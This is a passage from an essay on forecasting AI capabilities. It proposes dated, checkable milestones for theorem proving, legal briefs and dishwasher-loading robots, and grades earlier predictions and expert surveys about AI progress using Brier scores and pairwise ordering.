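"A theorem" could mean a student exercise or the Riemann Hypothesis, so the definition matters more here than any heuristic. One possible test uses 50 theorems from research papers published after the system's training ended. Experts state each theorem in Lean, and the system must prove at least 80% of them without searching the web. The system gets $300 and 72 hours per theorem, the limits Epoch AI set for FrontierMath Erdős. All of the theorems are provable, since people have already proved them.

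AI systems already prove many research-level statements, so a forecaster can extrapolate by running current and older models on similar theorems from 2026 and following the trend. The likely obstacle is Lean's library, because filling a gap in it could use up the budget. Proofs can be checked almost perfectly and developers care a great deal about mathematics, so 80% seems a fair probability of success by the end of 2028. If failures were mostly in fields that Lean's library hardly covers, and the library was growing slowly, the probability should fall to perhaps 60%.

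A harder version uses important open problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 under the same limits. To solve half, its log-odds of success would have to rise by 3.5. At the rate seen for OpenAI's research agents, that would take about two years, until the autumn of 2028. Borrowing a rate from another kind of work is hard to defend, and some of the problems may need ideas that are far out of reach. On the other hand, 17 of the 68 had solutions by the end of October 2026. A forecaster might give a 45% chance that, by the end of 2028, a system can solve half of a fresh set chosen in the same way. The set has to be fresh because later models' training data will include the published solutions.

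Both versions are equally checkable, so the gap between 80% and 45% comes from not knowing whether the open problems are within reach.

#### Drafting a legal brief

For the brief, suppose the system receives the complete file of a contested appeal and must produce, for less than $500, a document ready to submit. Experienced litigators compare it with a competent lawyer's brief without knowing which is which. The system passes if they judge its work as good or better in at least 50 of 100 cases and no more than two of its briefs contain an invented case or a false quotation.

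The automatic scoring heuristic suggests that this will take a long time, but results on similar work are already good. GPT-5.5 matched or beat experts in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, which includes lawyers' tasks. Those tasks take an expert about seven hours, and a brief might take 40. METR's formula can crudely adjust for the extra length. A task 5.7 times as long is about 2.5 doublings longer, which lowers the rate from 84.9% to about 55%. The formula describes success on software tasks, not comparisons between documents, so this estimate mainly suggests that current systems may be close to the standard and that extrapolation is the right method.

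The system is most likely to fail by exceeding the limit on false citations, but that is also the easiest part for a program to check, so 80% is a reasonable forecast for the end of 2028. The figure would be lower if litigators in a blind trial consistently found the system's arguments competent but badly chosen, because nobody has an automatic score for choosing the right argument.

The probability is lower if a client without a lawyer must be able to rely on the brief. The system would then have to avoid serious legal mistakes in perhaps 99 cases out of 100, a much higher standard than succeeding in half of the comparisons. It would also have to notice when the file omits something important, such as an agreement the client forgot to mention. Verifiability and context both become serious obstacles, because the client can't recognise a bad argument and the system may never learn what is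 missing. A probability of 25% by the end of 2028 would allow for faster progress on reliability than the 80% time horizons suggest.

#### Loading a dishwasher

The robot enters a kitchen from which its developer has no data. It has 20 minutes to load 20 dirty items, including glasses and cutlery, into the dishwasher so that water can reach them and nothing blocks the spray arm. It fails if it breaks anything or needs human help. It has mastered the task if it succeeds in 90 of 100 kitchens.

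Figure's trial in 30 homes is the closest measured result, although it involved toys, towels and beds. If the robot handled about 96% of toys correctly and did as well with dishes, it would load all 20 items in 44% of kitchens. To succeed in 90% of kitchens, it would need to get each item right about 99.5% of the time, or make about one eighth as many mistakes. Dishes are probably also harder than toys, because they are wet, slippery and breakable, and each has to fit around the others.

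A single trial on other chores doesn't give a trend to extrapolate, so the forecast has to rely more on the heuristics. The task's short length is little help in predicting success, since the difficulty lies in handling objects rather than planning. Scoring is easy enough. The least favorable condition is the slow speed of practice, and simulation helps less with wet plates than with walking. Data from human video is probably the best way around this, as it was for Figure's robot.

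One way to estimate the probability is to multiply two judgements. Suppose there is a 30% chance that by the end of 2028 some company's robot gets 99.5% of items right in kitchens where it has trained. If it does, suppose there is a 40% chance that it does as well in unfamiliar kitchens. The chance of both is then 12%. For the end of 2031, judgements of 70% and 65% give about 45%.

The low figure for 2028 comes partly from the required success rate. If the robot had to succeed in only half of the kitchens, it would need to get about 96.6% of items right, which is only slightly better than Figure's robot did with toys, and a probability of 60% would be easy to defend. An independent trial in which a robot loaded dishwashers successfully in 80% of unfamiliar kitchens would justify raising the forecast from 12% to well over 50%, but a video of one perfectly loaded dishwasher should hardly change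 it.

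## How earlier predictions turned out

Anyone will be able to grade the dishwasher forecast in January 2029, because it specifies the task, the conditions, a date and a probability. Most older rules for predicting AI lack at least two of these, so they are harder to grade fairly.

Testing a prediction also requires comparing it with simple rules. One is to assume that AI systems will still fail on the chosen date at whatever they fail at today. This rule is surprisingly hard to beat for difficult tasks over short periods. Another is to extend the recent trend. A forecast that does no better than these rules may be accurate, but its accuracy gives no reason to trust the theory behind it.

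### Scoring a probability and scoring an order

The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score. If *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Before their test of AI research agents, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve co-authors how likely the agents were to write a paper that the original authors would at least weakly accept. One said 95%, two said 10% or less, and the rest said between 20% and 60%. The original authors rejected both papers, so the outcome counts as 0. A forecast of 95% scores 0.90, one of 25% scores 0.06 and one of 10% scores 0.01. A good forecaster can score badly on a single result, so the score means little until it covers dozens of forecasts.

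Most heuristics predict an order, not a probability. An order's score is the share of task pairs it gets right, counting only pairs in which AI mastered one task before the other. If a rule predicts the order A, B, C, D, but AI masters B, then A, then C, and hasn't yet mastered D, the rule is wrong only about A and B. It gets five of the six pairs right, a score of 83%. Guessing would score 50% on average. The choice of pairs matters a lot, because a rule can score very well on pairs like bookkeeping and plumbing, which nearly every rule gets right.

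### Rules from before language models

In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which a worker can do by following explicit rules. They classed record-keeping and repetitive assembly as routine, but not medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuasion or truck driving, because nobody could write down the rules of those tasks for a programmer.

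The theory mainly explained how work had changed since the 1970s, and it did that well. Its predictions held until systems began to learn from examples instead of following stated rules. Language models now draft legal documents and change people's minds, although nobody has stated the rules for either task. Reclassifying these tasks as routine because they have been automated would leave the theory unable to predict anything.

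Levy and Murnane wrote in *The New Division of Labor* (2004) that a driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to take in so much information that they found it hard to imagine anyone discovering rules to reproduce the behaviour. This view was reasonable at the time, as no vehicle covered even a tenth of the course in a desert race for driverless vehicles held that year by the American defence research agency DARPA. But five vehicles finished the following year's race, and in 2010 Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles with people on board to take over if needed.

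The book is now a standard example of a failed prediction, but it gave no date, and the general public couldn't hail a driverless taxi until 2020. A 2004 forecast of "not within ten years" would have been good. The book's conclusion held for much longer than its reasoning, which failed once cars could learn to recognise their surroundings from data.

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne saw Google's self-driving cars as a sign that computers could now do tasks once thought beyond them. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they proposed three bottlenecks that would still limit automation: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then used nine O*NET measures, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. They estimated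 that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

Perception and manipulation has held up best as a predicted bottleneck, as the record of household robots shows. Social intelligence has held up less well, since AI systems have out-persuaded champion debaters, at least by text. Creative intelligence has also held up less well. Frey and Osborne thought the main obstacle to automating creative work was stating what people value in it clearly enough to program, but developers avoided this problem by training models on examples and on people's choices between responses.

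Some of the resulting order now looks backwards. Restaurant cooks had a 96% probability of automation and roofers 90%, while writers and authors had less than 4%. Nobody can judge the 47% estimate yet, because the estimates were about what would be technically possible and the two decades run until 2033. But as of 2026, ranking roofers as easier to automate than writers looks wrong.

In 2016 Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, offered managers a simpler rule: if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or in the near future. He reasoned that most commercial AI learned from labelled examples to turn an input into a simple output, such as a photograph into the name of the person in it. This worked well for recognising images and speech.

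Some people took Ng's rule to mean that tasks requiring longer thought are safe from automation, which it doesn't say. They were wrong by 2023, when GPT-4 could do software tasks that took a programmer four minutes. They had assumed that a system would always answer in one step, but language models can write out intermediate steps and use them. The rule as Ng stated it also has exceptions. A person knows at a glance what somebody across the table can see, but the models tested on written versions of that task did no better than guessing.

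In 2018 Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock published scores from a rubric of 23 statements about whether a task suits machine learning. Crowd workers applied it to about 2,000 work activities. Tasks scored high if they had clear inputs and outputs, plenty of digital data, quick feedback and some tolerance for error, and low if they needed dexterity, common sense or long chains of reasoning. Among occupations, concierges scored near the top and massage therapists at the bottom.

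The rubric's criteria for data and feedback have held up well, and they closely resemble the conditions that Wei and Karpathy proposed in 2025. The criterion that counted long reasoning against a task has not held up, because it reflected the systems of 2018, which learned one narrow task at a time from labelled data. Pretraining has since given models a great deal of background knowledge, and reinforcement learning has made them much better at long chains of reasoning. The rubric gave no dates, so we can check only the order in which it expected AI to master tasks.

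All five rules were based on how people built AI systems at the time. When a rule failed, it was usually because a new training method had removed the limit it was based on.

### What researchers expected in 2016

Expert surveys are easier to grade because they ask about a fixed list of tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016. Each of the survey's 32 narrower tasks went to a random group of at least 24 people. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to.

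Levermore (2023) checked which of the 32 tasks AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. The table combines some of his judgements with later results.

| Task | Year with a 50% chance, according to the researchers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Not achieved by February 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 |
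| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not achieved by late 2026 |
| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | Achieved by February 2023 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | Apparently not achieved by late 2026 |
| Write a history essay that earns a high grade at school | 2026 | 2023 |
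| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 |

Deciding when each task was achieved takes some judgement. The poker date is for Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at a six-player table, and the Python date is for OpenAI's Codex. Levermore judged the essay task unmet in February 2023, but a month later OpenAI released GPT-4, which earned the top mark in an American history exam for advanced school students. DeepSeek reported that a model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, in which the best human score was 90. The model used far more computation than an ordinary user would pay for.

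The researchers were too pessimistic about language, code and mathematics, and too optimistic about manual work. Their largest error was 25 years, for the Putnam mathematics competition. Robots now fold some kinds of laundry reliably, but much more slowly than a shop employee. Levermore found the same pattern across the whole list of tasks, with AI systems mastering text and code sooner than the forecasts implied, and robotics and games later.

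Only three of the 32 tasks clearly required a robot, so the evidence on physical tasks is thin. The third was to beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres on two legs. Its median predicted date was 2028, so it isn't overdue. Running also has little to do with dexterity, and robots were walking well before they could handle varied objects.

The Angry Birds milestone may be late for a different reason. The survey asked what a laboratory could do if it chose to, but Levermore could only count what laboratories had done and announced. If no leading laboratory worked on the game, the forecast could look wrong even if it was right. The same problem affects forecasts about any task that developers neglect.

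### Did the researchers know the order?

Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, and he estimates that the researchers had expected about nine. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). Multiplying all their predicted waiting times by 1.5 would have raised the score to 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 would have raised it to 0.29, so their sense of the overall pace was good. A "no change" forecast, which gives every task a probability of zero, would have scored 0.31.

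The researchers were less successful at predicting which tasks would come first. When Levermore randomly shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that they knew something about the order. But he shuffled only once, and the average over every possible shuffle of his figures would be about 0.27. A forecaster who expected the same nine successes but gave all 32 tasks an equal 28% chance would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the researchers.

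Comparing the tasks in pairs gives a similar result. Pairing each of the 10 achieved tasks with each of the 22 others makes 220 pairs. According to the median dates in Levermore's table, the researchers expected the achieved task first in 105 pairs and second in 57. The other 58 were ties, mostly because people tend to answer "ten years". Counting ties as half, the researchers ordered 61% of the pairs correctly, which is slightly better than guessing.

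Both scores are a little unfair to the researchers. When they gave a task a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten, Levermore treated the forecast for five and a half years as 10%, although it should have been slightly higher. Six of the 10 tasks that AI achieved had forecasts like this. He also calls his judgements somewhat subjective and gives a range of 7 to 15 for the number of tasks achieved.

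The wording of a question can shift a forecast by years. In the survey, researchers who were asked when AI would have a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song gave a median answer of ten years. Other researchers were asked how likely such a song was within ten years, and their median answer was 27.5%. A grader who used only the first version would think the field more optimistic than one who used only the second.

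### Later surveys

The research group AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the 2022 and 2023 answers with those from 2016. The expected date had moved later for 15 of 18 tasks. Some of this is unavoidable, since a task that AI hasn't mastered by the expected date, such as folding laundry, needs a new date. From 2022 to 2023, when ChatGPT came out, dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks, and the average across all 32 moved one year earlier.

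The 2023 survey also added tasks closer to current work. The 2,778 researchers gave AI at least an even chance by 2028 of building a payment-processing website from scratch and of fine-tuning a language model without help. Current coding agents do much of this kind of work, so AI seems more likely to master these tasks before the forecast date than after it. That date is still more than a year away.

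Forecasts for AI in general have moved much more consistently. The survey defines high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), researchers gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2047 in the 2023 survey and by 2042 in the 2024 survey. Forecasters who use all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. The repeated moves towards the present suggest the earlier forecasts were too late, though they can't be graded until the event happens.

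It isn't clear which way the choice of respondents biases these surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Portfolio.hu reports the opposite concern about the 2024 round, that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The survey found its respondents through academic publications, and these companies now publish less.

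### Forecasts of test scores

Benchmarks leave much less room for dispute about whether a task has been achieved. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments). Its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes a question about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

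After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. It reached the experts' figure for the end of 2030 about five years early. The problems change every quarter, so later scores could be lower, but the institute says it will count at least 33% when it grades the question. This task meets most of Wei's conditions, so a forecaster using verifiability might have expected faster progress than the experts did.

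The same institute had seen this error before. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reviews 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament. Language models scored much higher than participants had expected on tests of competition mathematics, general academic knowledge and understanding long texts. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, perhaps because they relied too much on predicting "no change", which works well for most political questions.

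Predictions can also be too optimistic, even for tasks with an answer key. *2025 in AI predictions* records a public prediction that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. The best score it lists is 37.2%, and the record was still below 75% in September 2026.

In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) scored his own predictions at 0.22, which he called slightly better than chance. He did best where he knew the field and could extend a numerical trend, and worse where he had relied on a few optimistic experts or a vague sense that a subject was "hot".

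A newer forecast, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, can be checked at the end of 2026. The institute's experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tests would reach 3.4 hours by then, up from 1.5 hours in April. Superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours and the public predicted 3. The groups differed much more on when the horizon would reach eight hours, with median dates of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public, so those forecasts will be more useful for judging which group forecasts best.

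### Grading Erdil's order

Erdil published a prediction on 27 December 2024 of the order in which AI would automate different kinds of work. He expected abstract research, software engineering, digital art and parts of senior management to be automated before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. About two years of evidence are available to test this prediction.

AI has advanced in software and mathematics as quickly as Erdil could have hoped, but its progress in research is more mixed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the progress on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results. No model from 2024 scored above 21% on its hardest tasks, but a model from late 2025 reached 78%, and the benchmark's maintainers now consider it solved. The top score on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, rose from 17% to 64% in the 16 months to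 February 2026. But no agent tested on PRBench reproduced a physics paper from start to finish, and experts rejected the papers written by the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested. Erdil's prediction was about the "abstract reasoning parts" of research, so these failures count against it only if weak reasoning caused them. That was arguably the case for the rejected papers, where the agents showed poor judgement about experiments.

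Nobody has a good measure for the rest of the early group. There is no accepted test of whether AI can write novels as well as a professional, and no trial of AI in senior management. Because Erdil didn't rank the four early groups against each other, a grader can only score pairs that compare desk work with skilled manual work, such as software with plumbing. Erdil gets these pairs right, but Moravec, Wei, Karpathy and nearly anyone else would too.

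The forecast should also be compared with a simple extrapolation of recent trends. A week before Erdil's essay appeared, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, where earlier models had solved under 2%. It had also done very well on programming tests. Someone who expected the fastest-improving fields of 2024 to keep improving would also have put mathematics and software first. Erdil's order has a good record so far, but his theory has not yet predicted anything that extrapolating the trend would have missed.

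His less obvious predictions, such as a large rise in senior managers' productivity, would be a better test. If robots repair cars by 2030 but AI makes little difference to management, he will have been wrong in a way the simple trend doesn't account for.

### Grading Wei's claim

In July 2025 Wei wrote that any solvable problem meeting his five conditions would be solved "in the next few years". It is too early to call this wrong. The rapid rise in scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier is encouraging, but those problems don't meet his condition of graded scores, because their answers are either right or wrong.

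Apart from the vagueness of "solvable", it can be hard to tell whether a system has solved a problem that meets all five. In his hexagon example, AlphaEvolve found a smaller outer hexagon than anyone had before, but that doesn't prove it is the smallest possible. For many problems with graded scores, nobody knows the best possible score, so nobody can say whether a system has solved the problem or only improved on earlier attempts.

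A grader could fix this by choosing, say, 50 such problems now and recording the best human result for each. The prediction would be that AI will beat at least 45 of those results by the end of 2028. For comparison, experts would judge AI's progress over the same period on 50 tasks that no program can score. If AI improved as much on those tasks, Wei's explanation would be wrong, even though he was right about the problems he named.

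### Hindsight

The five older rules make a poor sample because they are ones people still cite. People repeat rules that matched a famous success or failed spectacularly, like the doubts about driving, but a rule that failed unremarkably in 1995 has probably been forgotten. The 2016 survey is better evidence because all 32 of its tasks were published before anyone knew the results. Forecasting websites that keep every question are also better evidence. *Exploring Metaculus’s AI track record* examined 64 resolved yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones about AI on the site Metaculus and found that the combined forecasts clearly beat simple baselines.

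People also change their view of a task once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this habit in *Machines Who Think*, and a popular saying, Tesler's theorem, defines AI as "whatever hasn't been done yet". Many people considered chess a test of intelligence until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Critics then dismissed the win as brute force. Some of that criticism was fair, since Deep Blue could only play chess. But if every task a machine masters stops counting as real thinking, the rule "AI can't do tasks that need real thinking" can never be proved wrong.

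Whether a prediction has come true can depend on its exact wording. One task in the 2016 survey was to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals "routinely and autonomously", and the researchers' median prediction was about 2059. The hundreds of papers OpenAI released in October 2026 don't clearly meet this milestone, because the survey's description also required the system to come up with the theorems itself, and OpenAI's model was mostly working on problems that mathematicians had already posed.
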